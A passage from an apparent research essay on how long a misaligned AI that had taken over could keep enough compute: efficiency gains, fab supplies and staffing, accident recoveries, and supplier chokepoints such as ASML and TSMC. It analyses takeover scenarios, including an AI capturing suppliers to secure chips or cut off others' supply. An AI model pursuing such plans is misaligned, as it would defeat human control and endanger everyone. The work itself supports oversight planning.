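These estimates come from years in which training runs grew enormously, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) suggests that much of the gain depended on that growth. The researchers trained small language models using the LSTM, the standard design before 2017, and the Transformer, which replaced it. The Transformer needed about one-eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach a modest level of performance, and one twenty-ninth to reach a higher level. Extrapolating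 to 1.3 × 10²² operations, roughly what a typical notable model took to train in 2023, they account for a 3,360-fold gain since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this came from two changes that help more as training grows: the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. The other changes they included produced a gain of about 2.6-fold over the eleven years.

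A 2.6-fold gain spread over those years is a g of 0.09, almost exactly the break-even rate for a 9% loss of chips. An AI with only gains of this kind would keep its output about steady with a 9% loss and slowly increase it with a 3% loss.

The split between the two kinds of gain is uncertain because the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude, starting from models with at most 29 million parameters. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* later estimated that, with data and model size held fixed, progress was about 1.6-fold a year, a g of 0.47.

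*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with an extreme model. Let A be the quality of the algorithms and T the computation used in training. In the usual model, capability is A × T, so doubling the quality of the algorithms makes up for losing half the chips. In the extreme model, capability is T multiplied by whichever of A and T is smaller. Once A is larger than T, better algorithms add no capability, and halving the computation cuts capability to a quarter. But the paper also offers an explanation that is more hopeful for the AI: researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they were planning large training runs. An AI with a shrinking stock of chips would look for algorithms that suit small ones.

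The AI would keep the gains already made, at least for a long time, even as its stock of chips shrank. One H100 running for a year at 40% of its top speed does about 10²² operations, roughly the scale of the 2023 training runs in the extrapolation. Ten thousand H100s could repeat the 54 days of Llama 3 training in about three months. But the AI would lose the further gains that come from ever larger training runs.

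### How fast running a model has become cheaper

The price of using a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen even faster than the computation needed to train one, but part of that fall would not help an AI that could not get new chips. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) used the lowest prices on offer between April 2024 and November 2025 to calculate the cost of running each model on tests of science, mathematics and programming. For a given score, the cost fell five- to tenfold a year. Some of this came from cheaper hardware and some from competition between sellers. To remove the effect of competition, they looked at models that anyone can download and run, since these should sell for little more than the cost of the computing. After they also allowed for better hardware, the remaining fall, due to better software, was about threefold a year, a g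 of 1.1.

That figure varies with the test and the level of performance. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a 90% interval of 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold a year on the science test. Even 1.5-fold is several times the break-even rate.

More recent examples show the same trend. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two OpenAI models that each solved about 27% of a set of very hard mathematics problems. The model from April 2025 used 43 million tokens (the word fragments that language models write), while the one from December used 5 million. The later model's tokens cost more each, so the total cost fell by about two-thirds in eight months. In June 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Terra performed competitively with GPT-5.5 at half the price (quoted in Willison 2026). The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matches Fable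 5 on aggregated benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger model in the same series, came within a point of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a general index of ability at a third of the cost.

However, prices can also fall for reasons unrelated to software. Fortune reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had cut the price of another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80%. An economist it interviewed attributed falling prices partly to pressure on the laboratories and partly to customers choosing simpler models, neither of which would let a chip do more work.

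The estimates of g differ widely, partly because they measure different things:

| Source | What it measures | Gain per year | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues | Training, only gains that don't depend on scale | 1.09-fold | 0.09 |
| Gundlach | Training, with data and model size fixed | 1.6-fold | 0.47 |
| Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues | Training, all gains they account for | 2.1-fold | 0.74 |
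| Tadepalli | Weighted average of four estimates | 2.5-fold | 0.92 |
| Ho and colleagues | Training, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8-fold | 1.0 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running, without hardware or competition | 3-fold | 1.1 |
| Epoch AI | Training, with better data and later stages | 10-fold | 2.3 |
| MIRI | Training, catching up to a known capability | 60-fold | 4.1 |

All but the lowest are well above a 9% loss rate. But they describe an industry with growing numbers of researchers and chips, while an AI on its own would have to produce the gains with fewer chips each year.

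### Where the savings come from

Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters, and its training took 3% as much computation as the original's, according to Epoch AI. That 3% doesn't include training the original. Distillation reduces the computation needed for an existing capability but doesn't by itself produce a higher one, because someone first has to train a model that has it.

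An AI that expected its chips to fail could do this work early. Tadepalli cites an estimate that developers can cut the computation needed to run a model by about a factor of ten if they use 10 to 100 times as much to train it. The AI could do the extra training while it still had millions of chips, then run the resulting small models for decades on the few that were left. Small models would also make salvaged graphics cards more useful. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models that could run on a consumer GPU were a year or less behind the most capable models.

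Lower numerical precision saves memory. Developers often train models with 16 bits for each parameter, but a finished model usually works almost as well with 8, and often with 4. The two-trillion-parameter model from the earlier example takes up 25 H100s at 8 bits and would fit on 13 at 4 bits. Older chips lack circuits for arithmetic in the newest low-precision formats, but they can still save memory and time spent moving data by storing the parameters compactly and expanding them just before use. Precision can't go much lower, since a parameter needs at least about one bit.

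Sparse expert models (also called mixture-of-experts models) divide much of the network into experts and use only a few of them for each token. The Chinese company DeepSeek, which had limited access to advanced chips, built a model called V3 that has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion at a time. Drawing on other studies, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues estimate that sparse models roughly halve the computation needed for training. They save much less memory, because all the experts have to be available. Storing V3 at 8 bits per parameter takes nine H100s. *The Price of Progress* finds that ordinary dense models are still the cheapest choice at low levels of performance, perhaps because experts stop being useful below a certain size.

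Better software for running models can get more work out of chips of any age. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once, which is faster than having the large model write them one by one. Other methods reduce the memory a model needs to keep track of a long text, so one chip can work on more tasks at once. Developers also train models to reason in fewer words.

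The savings from different methods don't simply multiply. When Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested a set of improvements one at a time, the separate gains implied a combined gain of 21.7-fold, but using them all together gave only 7.9-fold. AI companies already use every method described above, so an AI that took over their models would start with most of these savings and need to find new methods to save more.

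Some of those savings depended on human work. Ho thinks better training data accounts for a large part of recent progress, and AI companies spend billions of dollars on data, much of it to pay human experts. An AI alone would have to generate its own data. This may be possible, since developers already train models on text that other models wrote, but the past rate of progress depended partly on human work that the AI would no longer have.

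A fixed level of performance is also the wrong measure for an AI that can't yet run a chip industry, because it would need to become more capable. *The Price of Progress* finds that the cost of running the most capable models has risen 3- to 18-fold a year. Even for a fixed capability, test scores may exaggerate the savings. Epoch AI warns that distilled models do disproportionately well on standard tests and tend to be more brittle, which is a serious fault in a model that has to repair machines nobody else understands.

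### Can AI do the research itself?

Finding better algorithms requires running experiments on chips. If the AI set aside half its chips for research, its other work would immediately fall by half. If better algorithms tripled efficiency every year, that work would return to its earlier level in about eight months. If efficiency rose by 9% a year, the recovery would take about eight years, even if no chips failed.

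Research also becomes harder as the easy improvements run out. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of total research has increased efficiency roughly 2.1-fold, with wide uncertainty. If an AI did as much research in its first year as people had done in total, it would roughly double its efficiency that year. At the same pace, the next doubling would take two years and the one after that four. To avoid this slowdown, the AI would have to use its growing efficiency to run more AI researchers. In Tadepalli's simulations, research with a fixed stock of chips speeds up indefinitely in 49% of cases. But the model leaves out the chips that experiments need, and it assumes a fixed human staff keeps doing whatever AI can't.

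Economists disagree about whether more or better researchers can make up for a shortage of chips for experiments. Tadepalli cites a study in which Whitfill and Wu found that researchers can readily substitute for chips if computing power means all research computing, but not at all if it means the size of the largest experiments. Small experiments may also miss the best ideas, because a change that helps mainly at large scale can look unimpressive at small scale.

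An AI can get more from the same chips by choosing its experiments well, and the best models already do this better than human experts on some tasks. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models eight research problems, such as selecting training data and training small language models. The models proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one H100. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best attempt by human experts, 24 of whom worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem.

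On TasteVal, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), typically reaching the same score with less than half the computation. For the leading models, this ratio has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. If 9% of the remaining chips failed each year, a 2.3-fold gain would offset about nine years of failures in the hardware available for experiments, provided it carried over to large groups of chips. That is uncertain because TasteVal measured experiments done one after another on a single chip.

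The models' final scores improved much more slowly, doubling about every 15 months with no sign of acceleration. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a novel component. Most tuned or combined known methods, but so did most of the human experts' submissions. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from an older model, Opus 5.0. Its efficiency fell by about half, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. Overall, these results are good evidence that AI can find incremental savings without human researchers, at least where it can measure its progress. An AI that needed savings of only 9% a year might not need more original ideas.

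### The least hardware a capable AI could need

Memory limits how far these savings can go. A model's parameters have to be stored where the chip can reach them quickly. Epoch AI thinks there is probably a size below which no model can be a good general-purpose agent, however well its developers distil it. Nobody knows what that size is. An H100's 80 gigabytes can hold at most 160 billion parameters at 4 bits each, and that would leave no room for the text the model is processing.

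The human brain is the only working example of a human-level mind, so people often use it to estimate how much computation such a mind needs. In a 2020 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ operations per second are more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and considered anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Carlsmith's main estimate is therefore about one H100, with a range from a hundredth of a chip to a hundred chips, which fits Byrnes's view that one chip may be enough for a human-level mind.

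The comparison is much less favourable for memory. The brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. Storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, the memory of 1,250 H100s. A model may need far less, since today's models do much skilled work with about a hundredth as many parameters as the brain has synapses. Noosphere89, who argued with Byrnes about scavenging, expects the first AI systems able to transform the world to be inefficient prototypes that need far more computation than Byrnes assumes. Both could be right, because Byrnes's figure is for what is possible, and the first systems may be less efficient than that.

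If one chip per copy is the limit, an AI that now needs eight can become at most eight times more efficient. At a threefold gain per year, it would reach the limit in under two years. The brain isn't a strict lower bound, though, because designing a chip factory may not take everything a brain does.

For an AI that needs 1,000 copies and starts with 40 million H100e, the hardware each copy needs affects L as follows:

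| H100s per copy | Steady loss, 9% a year | Wear-out (k = 3, η = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | 39 years | 15 years |
| 100 | 67 years | 18 years |
| 8 | 95 years | 20 years |
| 1 | 118 years | 22 years |
| 0.01 | 169 years | 25 years |

If chips wear out at about the same age, cutting the compute each copy needs by a factor of 125,000 gives the AI only ten more years. Efficiency would make a much bigger difference to how much work the AI could do in the meantime. With an eightfold gain, the 15 million H100e left after ten years on the wear-out curve would do three times the work of the original 40 million, and the AI could have the extra copies work on making chips.

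## What a chip fab needs to keep running

Better software gets more work out of the chips an AI already has, but only fabs can make new ones. Premise 3 of the argument is that fabs depend on suppliers and technicians. T, the time an AI would need to get its own chip supply going, depends partly on how soon a fab stops without them and how hard it is to restart.

### From bare silicon to accelerator

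Wafers arrive at the fab bare and polished, each 300 millimetres across. To add a patterned layer, the fab's machines, which the industry calls tools, do roughly the following:

1. Deposition: a tool covers the wafer with a thin film of metal, insulator or silicon.
2. Resist coating: a second tool spins on photoresist, a liquid that changes chemically when light hits it.
3. Exposure: a lithography machine projects a pattern onto the resist from a mask, a plate that holds the pattern for one layer. A developing liquid then washes away part of the resist.
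4. Etching: plasma or acid removes the film wherever the resist no longer covers it.
5. Doping: a beam fires atoms such as boron into the silicon to change how it conducts.
6. Polishing: a pad and a gritty liquid flatten the surface for the next layer.
7. Inspection: microscopes and sensors look for defects and measure how well the layers line up.

A chip has dozens of layers, though not every layer needs every step. *Semiconductor Manufacturing Process*, a guide from the inspection software vendor Averroes, puts the total at over 1,000 steps for an advanced node. TSMC's first 3 nm process used EUV light for about 25 layers, almost twice as many as its 5 nm process, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis.

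Probes then test each chip on the wafer, and a saw or laser cuts the chips apart. Memory fabs make HBM by thinning their finished chips and stacking eight or more of them. A packaging plant mounts the processors that passed beside stacks of HBM, on a base with wiring fine enough to connect them, and tests the complete accelerator. Making accelerators therefore requires a processor fab, a memory fab and a packaging plant, and production stops if any of the three stops.

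Packaging also puts many expensive parts at risk together. If a package holds two processors and eight memory stacks, and each part has a 1% chance of a fault during assembly, about 10% of packages will fail. The good parts in a failed package are usually lost too.

An ordinary wafer takes about 12 weeks to make and an advanced one 14 to 20, according to *10 Semiconductor Manufacturing Process Steps to Enhance Business Efficiency* from ALKU, a staffing firm. Packaging, testing and delivery can bring the total to 26 weeks, so after a long stoppage the first new accelerators might arrive half a year after the first wafer went in. A wafer that goes through 1,000 steps in 16 weeks averages only about nine a day, because wafers spend most of their time in the fab waiting, as EmbeddedRelated explains. An operator can move some wafers to the front of every queue, but this delays the others.

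Yield is the share of chips that work. Making a chip takes so many steps that each has to be nearly perfect. If every step had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruining a given chip, only 37% of chips would survive 1,000 steps. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, 90% would survive.

Large chips are the hardest to make, because each has more area in which a defect can fall. A simple model gives the yield as

Y = e^(−A × D)

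where A is the chip's area and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. The H100's processor covers about 8 square centimetres. With D = 0.1 its yield would be 45%, but with D = 1 it would be about 1 in 3,000. A wafer has room for about 60 such processors, so the fab would get one good one from every 50 wafers. A chip of one square centimetre would still have a yield of 37%. Nvidia improves its real yield by selling H100s with some of their processing blocks switched off, so a defect in one block need not ruin the chip. Even so, a fab that became somewhat dirtier or less precise could lose the ability to make large accelerators while it still made plenty of small chips.

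### What has to arrive, and how soon

A fab stops within a second of losing some inputs, but could run for months without others. In this table, the times for helium and special gases are based on stocks that companies have reported, and the rest are rough estimates.

| Input | Use | Work stops after |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Runs the tools, air filters and safety systems | Less than a second |
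| Ultrapure water | Rinses wafers between steps | Hours to a few days |
| Nitrogen | Keeps air and moisture away from wafers | Hours to a few days, unless the site makes its own |
| Helium | Cools wafers and reveals leaks | Two to six months |
| Special gases and liquids | Deposit and etch films | Three to six months |
| Photoresist | Carries the pattern | A few months, and it spoils within about a year |
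| Bare silicon wafers | Become the chips | Weeks to months |
| Masks | Hold the patterns | Seldom, but losing one stops the product it belongs to |
| Spare parts | Keep tools running | Days to years, depending on the part |

A fab uses up photoresist on every wafer but reuses its masks (Sean 2026, *Photoresist vs Photomask*). An AI that took over a fab and kept making the same chip would therefore have little trouble with masks, but it would need a new set for each new design.

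Electricity is the most urgent input. The Dutch chipmaker NXP reports that losing power, gas or water for even a fraction of a second pauses a fab's systems, and staff then recheck the equipment and wafers. Backup generators protect the chemical tanks and safety systems, not production. TSMC says in its annual report that grid dips and surges have sometimes interrupted its work. A 30-minute power cut at a Samsung fab in 2018 reportedly destroyed 3% of the world's supply of NAND, the memory in phones and solid-state drives (Shaik, 2021, *Samsung temporarily shuts down its chip plant in Texas*). That presumably means 3% of one month's supply.

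Fabs purify their own water and can't store much of it, because very pure water picks up impurities from whatever it touches. TSMC lists drought among its risks and has built plants to recycle industrial water.

The 2026 helium shortage is the best test of how fabs cope when a supply is cut off. On 28 February 2026, Iranian strikes hit the gas complex in Qatar that supplied about a third of the world's helium, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz stopped shipments. Helium has no good substitute in chip-making and is hard to stockpile. Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* explains that liquid helium usually has to reach its user within 45 days, before it warms and escapes, and cites a consultant who thought chipmakers could store about six weeks' supply. TrendForce's *Under Qatar's Shadow* (2026) reports larger stocks of over two months at TSMC and about six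 months at Samsung and SK Hynix. The Taiwanese memory maker Winbond told reporters that it usually holds one to two quarters' supply of critical gases and materials.

Stored helium also leaks, at roughly 1% a day according to Technical Review Middle East. At that rate, a 60-day supply would last about 47 days and a 180-day supply about 103.

Chipmakers were still running normally in late June 2026 despite the helium shortage, according to Petroni and Orru in *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*. Hutcheson (2026), in *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update*, also found no measurable effect on chip production after ten weeks. But Reuters' *Helium Shipment Disruption Begins Impacting Chip Production* (2026) quoted executives in late March who said that the shortage had started to affect some production. In June, Kara (2026), in *Helium Supply Shock and Semiconductor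 Volatility*, wrote that East Asian fabs had almost used up their 60-to-90-day helium stocks and that rationing would follow.

Petroni and Orru attribute this to varied suppliers, large stocks and money. Chip companies use only about a quarter of the world's helium and can outbid nearly everyone else for it. Underground caverns hold more helium than the industry uses in a year. Hutcheson adds that TSMC recovers 80–90% of the helium it uses. It is less clear how much Taiwan depended on Qatar. TrendForce puts Qatar's share of Taiwan's helium at about 30%, while Hsiao (2026), in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, puts Qatar's share of Taiwan's rare gas imports at nearly 88%.

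If an AI killed everyone, it would have no rival buyers for the gas, and the caverns could supply its fabs for over a year. But it would have to pump the gas out, purify it, liquefy it and carry it across an ocean. In 2026, the stocks kept production going because thousands of people found new suppliers and moved the gas.

Other materials may have smaller reserves. *Samsung, SK Hynix suppliers seek war-cost payback after US-Iran shock* (Chen, 2026) reports that by the end of the 106-day war, Korean memory makers' suppliers had run down their stocks of special gases and of precursors, the chemicals that form films on the wafer. *AI chip race sends WF6 prices soaring after Japan supply shock* (Liang, 2026) reports that stocks of tungsten hexafluoride, a gas that fabs use to deposit tungsten, were also low across the industry in June.

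Spare parts are the least predictable input, because a tool contains thousands of them. Even tool makers wait up to 40 months for some critical parts (Wang 2026, *Chip equipment makers face waits of up to 40 months for critical parts*). Much of that time is spent in a queue, while chipmakers are building fabs as fast as they can. But a fab that lacks a part it needs has to take it from another tool or do without it.

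### The people in the fab

A leading fab employs a few thousand people, but hardly any of them touch a wafer. Overhead vehicles carry sealed boxes of wafers between tools, and software routes them. The staff mostly maintain the tools and diagnose problems.

| People | What they do | What machines already do |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment technicians | Clean the tools' chambers, replace worn parts, free stuck wafers | Report faults and schedule the work |
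| Process engineers | Change the settings when results drift in an unfamiliar way | Make small routine corrections |
| Yield engineers | Trace defects to the step that caused them | Photograph and sort the defects |
| Facilities staff | Maintain the water, gas, air and power systems | Control flows and raise alarms |
| Suppliers' field engineers | Install, repair and recalibrate their own company's tools | Collect data for remote diagnosis |

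Tool makers station field engineers at their customers' fabs because no fab's own staff fully understand every machine it owns. For example, an EUV machine makes its light by firing a laser at tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin a second. The tin gradually dirties a large mirror, and engineers from ASML periodically replace the mirror and the device that makes the droplets. They then realign the machine and show that it prints accurately before the fab resumes production with it.

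This last stage, qualification, follows most repairs. A technician may finish the mechanical work in two hours, but then the tool runs test wafers and someone checks them for particles. A repair can look successful even though a slightly wrong seal is shedding particles onto every wafer that passes through. Inspection during production should catch most such faults, but because the process takes 16 weeks, weeks of production could go through the tool before the final test revealed a fault that inspection had missed.

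### Four accidents

Accidental stoppages provide better evidence than job descriptions of how fragile fabs are and how fast people can repair them.

A fire began before dawn on 19 March 2021 in a fab at Naka, Japan, owned by Renesas, which makes chips for cars. It started when too much current flowed through a copper-plating tool. Renesas reported that the fire burned 11 tools, about 2% of the total, and about 5% of the clean room, the hall with filtered air where the tools stand. Renesas' *UPDATE 4* (2021) raised the number of affected tools to 23, but found that about three-quarters of the wafers in process could still become products.

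Workers reinforced beams, cleared soot and replaced the air filters in the ceiling, and the clean room was running again after three weeks. According to Renesas' *UPDATE 5* (2021), partner companies, tool makers, materials suppliers and builders sent as many as 1,600 people a day. Production restarted on 17 April at just under 10% of capacity. By then, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 6* (2021), the company had arranged to get 17 of the 23 tools in April. It could do without another four for the time being, because the new tools were faster and other production could fill the gap.

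Renesas aimed to return to full capacity by the end of May but reached it on 24 June, 97 days after the fire (Renesas, *UPDATE 10*, 2021). It expected shipments to recover about a month later. Renesas' *UPDATE 8* (2021) estimated the lost operating profit at about 23.9 billion yen, or about $220 million.

The Texas freeze of February 2021 cut off power, gas and water to several fabs in Austin. NXP shut its two fabs there on 15 February with only hours of warning, though the company normally takes about a week to idle a fab safely and two weeks to restart it. About 20 people stayed at each site around the clock to monitor the chemicals and machinery. The cold burst copper pipes in the air-handling units, which NXP had never expected to replace. Builders had to cut through the roof and use a 350-ton crane to replace them.

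Staff returned to NXP's clean rooms on 27 February and checked just under 1,000 tools in each fab, measuring the particles on every one. NXP (2021) announced on 11 March that it had resumed initial operations. The company lost about a month of production and expected to lose $100 million in revenue.

Samsung had more time to prepare because it had advance notice of the outage. An executive said this helped the company recover sooner than it expected, according to ChannelNews' *Texas Power and Water Outages Cost Samsung Over $347 Million*. Its Austin fab still took about six weeks to return to 90% of normal production. The stoppage affected 71,000 wafers and cost 300 to 400 billion won ($270–360 million by Data Center Dynamics' conversion), according to Kim (2021), *W400 bil. losses incurred from Austin fab shutdown*.

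TSMC recovered far more quickly from the earthquake of 3 April 2024, despite its magnitude of 7.2. The company evacuated some buildings and stopped production, but told Fortune (2024) that 70% of its tools were running again within 10 hours and that its EUV machines were unharmed. TrendForce's *TSMC to Recognize NTD 3 Billion Earthquake Loss* (2024) reports that all TSMC's fabs were back to normal within three days and that the loss after insurance was about $92 million.

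A weaker earthquake in January 2025, with a magnitude of 6.4, cost TSMC about NT$5.3 billion, compared with NT$3 billion for the stronger one. The company found no structural damage but had to scrap some wafers (TSMC, 2025). The loss was probably larger because this earthquake struck closer to TSMC's most advanced fabs, in southern Taiwan. In both earthquakes, the utilities, buildings and nearly all the tools survived, and staff were available within hours.

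Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina, is a main source of the high-purity quartz used to make the crucibles in which wafer makers melt silicon and grow it into crystals. One of the town's two producers, The Quartz Corp, stopped work on 26 September 2024 as Hurricane Helene approached, and the floods then wrecked roads, power lines and water pipes. The other, Sibelco, restarted production and shipments on 10 October, according to ABC News' *North Carolina maker of high-purity quartz back operating post-Helene*.

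The Quartz Corp later explained that it took longer to restart partly because up to a quarter of its workers were helping the town. It still expected no disruption to supply, because it had finished stock as well as raw quartz stored in Norway, where it purifies the quartz (The Quartz Corp, 2024). A mine is also much easier to restart than a fab. The company's plants were largely intact, and quartz left in the ground doesn't spoil.

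Recovery was slow where the clean room had lost its controlled air or key tools were missing, and fast where staff could inspect intact machines straight away. The amount of damage explains little about how long these stoppages lasted. The Naka fire affected only 23 tools, about 4% of the fab's total, but full recovery took over three months. The Texas fabs lost few tools but needed weeks of checks. TSMC's fabs shook violently but were back in operation in three days.

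Every recovery also relied on help from places the accident had not touched. Renesas replaced most of its ruined tools within weeks because tool makers had working factories and gave it priority, and NXP could hire a crane. If all fabs and their suppliers stopped at once, no one could offer such help. These recovery times are therefore far too short to apply to an AI restarting the industry alone, especially since the companies already knew how to run their fabs. The times are a better guide to a takeover that left the workers alive and willing to work, in which case even serious damage to one fab might delay the AI by only a few months.

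### If people stopped coming

None of these accidents shows how long a fab can run without staff, because people stayed on site or soon came back. A rough estimate has to start from how often tools need human attention. Some need cleaning every week or two, while others can run for months.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fab has 100 types of tool, ten of each type, and that a tool runs for 30 days on average before it stops and needs a person. The fab can't finish wafers once any one type has no working tool left. If the stops are random and independent and nobody attends to them, the fab has a 50% chance of reaching that point within about 28 days, when about 40% of its tools would still be running. Few fabs have ten of every tool. If ten of the types had only two tools each, that time would fall to about nine days.

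A wafer started after the people left would probably not finish the 16-week process. In 28 days at normal speed, only wafers already in the last quarter of the process could finish. An AI in control of the fab's software could stop starting new wafers and prioritize those closest to completion, and might finish half of the wafers in the building, or about eight weeks' output. Even if all of these became accelerators, they would add only about 14% to a stock growing 2.5-fold a year. On the wear-out curve used earlier, that would give the AI about six more weeks. In practice, many of the wafers would never become accelerators, because the memory fabs and packaging plants would be losing their tools as well.

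An advanced fab could therefore plausibly produce usable chips for one to six weeks, provided that its supplies of power, water and gases continued. Production could end within hours if a gas alarm shut the fab down and nobody could check that it was safe to restart. It could last for a few months if the AI kept tools running past their maintenance dates and accepted a falling yield. The extra defects would affect large accelerators first. If the power stations had also lost their workers, the grid would probably fail before most of the tools did.

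An abandoned fab would also get harder to restart. NXP had to cut holes in a roof after less than two weeks without people in its clean rooms, even though it had 20 people at each site the whole time. Over several years, seals would dry out, pipes would corrode and stored chemicals would spoil or leak. An AI that expected to use the fab later would need robots, or people who still worked for it, to keep the air dry and the chemicals safe from the first week.

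## A few suppliers as a lever for people and a target for capture

A chip fab can't run without its suppliers, and some of what it needs comes from only one company in the world. People who control such a company could in principle cut a misaligned AI off from new chips, but an AI that controlled the company could secure its own supply or cut off everyone else's.

### How an EUV machine works

The smallest feature that a lithography machine can print depends on its light and its optics:

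CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD (critical dimension) is the size of the feature, and λ is the wavelength of light. NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather, and k₁ depends on how finely the chipmaker has tuned the rest of the process. The best older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nm and reach an NA of 1.35 by keeping a layer of water between the lens and the wafer (immersion). With k₁ = 0.3, they can print features of about 43 nm. An EUV machine has an NA of only 0.33, but its wavelength is 13.5 nm, so it can print features of about 12 nm with the same k₁.

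According to *The Silicon Leash*, the machine makes EUV light by hitting each droplet of molten tin with two laser pulses. The first flattens the droplet, and the second turns it into a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose electrons and give off the light.

Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror reflects about 70% of the light that reaches it. The light typically reflects eleven times, which leaves about 2% of it (0.7¹¹). The light source therefore has to be very powerful, and the mirrors have to be smooth to almost the width of an atom.

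Nikon and Canon compete with ASML in DUV machines, but neither brought an EUV machine to market. ASML spent over €6 billion on the technology, and in 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC bought shares in the company and helped pay for its research. A rival would now have to spend a comparable sum to win part of a market of about 50 machines a year. It would also need another source of mirrors, because ASML has an exclusive arrangement with Carl Zeiss SMT, the German company that makes them.

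### Machines, parts and engineers

ASML sold 48 EUV machines in 2025 and 44 in 2024, according to its *Strategic report* for 2025. It has sold about 300 since 2018. The company can't keep up with orders. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* that it had planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028. ASML still expects to fall short of demand in both years, according to Nordqvist (2026) in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*.

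ASML rates its main EUV machine at 220 wafers an hour. Running at that speed 70% of the time, with 25 EUV layers per wafer, one machine could handle about 54,000 wafers a year. At 60 large processors per wafer and the 45% yield from the earlier example, that is more than a million working processors. Real machines are slower, but even a tenth of this output would be over ten times the 10,000 H100e used earlier as a minimum stock. To stop an AI from replacing its most essential chips, people would therefore have to deny it every EUV machine and its surrounding fab.

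About 900 companies supply parts for ASML's products, and roughly 80% of the bill of materials comes from outside suppliers. Zeiss is ASML's only source of lenses, mirrors and other critical optics, and its output limits how many machines ASML can build. ASML warns that it would effectively be unable to do business if Zeiss stopped production for a long time.

About 10,000 of ASML's 44,000 employees support customers, many of them as service engineers in the fabs. With this care, about 95% of the machines sold in the past 30 years are still in use. But the knowledge needed to maintain them can be lost. To keep the PAS 5500, a model from the early 1990s, running until at least 2035, ASML has had to recover old documents and reverse-engineer its own product, partly because experienced engineers are retiring and suppliers no longer support some parts.

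### Other suppliers with few rivals

Lithography is the best-known example of supplier concentration, but several other stages of chipmaking depend on one to three companies. The figures for ASML and Zeiss come from ASML, and the rest are rounded estimates for 2025.

| What accelerator production needs | Who supplies it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML, Netherlands | All |
| Optics for those machines | Zeiss, Germany | All |
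| Tools that coat wafers for EUV and develop them | Tokyo Electron, Japan | Nearly all |
| Tools that inspect EUV masks using EUV light | Lasertec, Japan | Nearly all |
| Processors at the most advanced nodes | TSMC, Taiwan | About 90% |
| HBM | SK Hynix and Samsung, South Korea; Micron, United States | Nearly all between them, with SK Hynix the largest |
| Insulating film for the boards inside chip packages | Ajinomoto, Japan | Over 90% |

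TSMC's share is harder to explain than ASML's, because Samsung and Intel can buy the same machines. *The Silicon Leash* attributes it to experience. It estimates that over 90% of the chips TSMC made at the 3 nm node in 2025 worked, compared with about 50% of Samsung's. Chipmakers rarely publish yields, so these figures are uncertain, but the gap has lasted for years. Anyone who obtained ASML's machines would still be far from matching TSMC.

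### The case for a lever

All the companies in the table are in the United States or places friendly to it. Their governments already cooperate on controlling chip technology, and a few decisions could stop the supply of new accelerators.

The stages also form a chain, so stopping any one of them stops production. Suppose, with invented numbers, that production depends on ten suppliers with no substitute, and that each has a 10% chance of realising that it is serving a misaligned AI and refusing to continue. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Having several suppliers at the same stage makes production harder to stop. Any one of the three HBM makers could keep the AI supplied, so all three would have to refuse. If each independently had a 50% chance of refusing, the chance that all three would do so would be only 12.5%.

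How soon a refusal would affect the AI depends on who refuses. These are rough estimates:

| Refusal | What the AI loses | When |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and other sellers stop deliveries | New accelerators | Within days |
| TSMC stops starting wafers | New processors | After about four to six months, once wafers already in production run out |
| ASML stops servicing EUV machines | Existing fab capacity | Over weeks to months, as machines fail |
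| ASML stops selling EUV machines | Growth in fab capacity | After a year or more |

In each case the AI would stop gaining hardware but keep the chips it already had. People would also lose their own supply of new chips unless they could tell the AI's orders from everyone else's.

The allied countries don't control the whole supply chain, either. China processes 85–90% of the world's rare earths, according to *The Silicon Leash*, and ASML's machines contain rare-earth magnets. China restricted exports of some rare earths in 2025, then suspended the restrictions for a year under a trade deal with the United States. ASML had begun preparing in early 2024 and reports no material effect on its customers.

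### Export controls as a test

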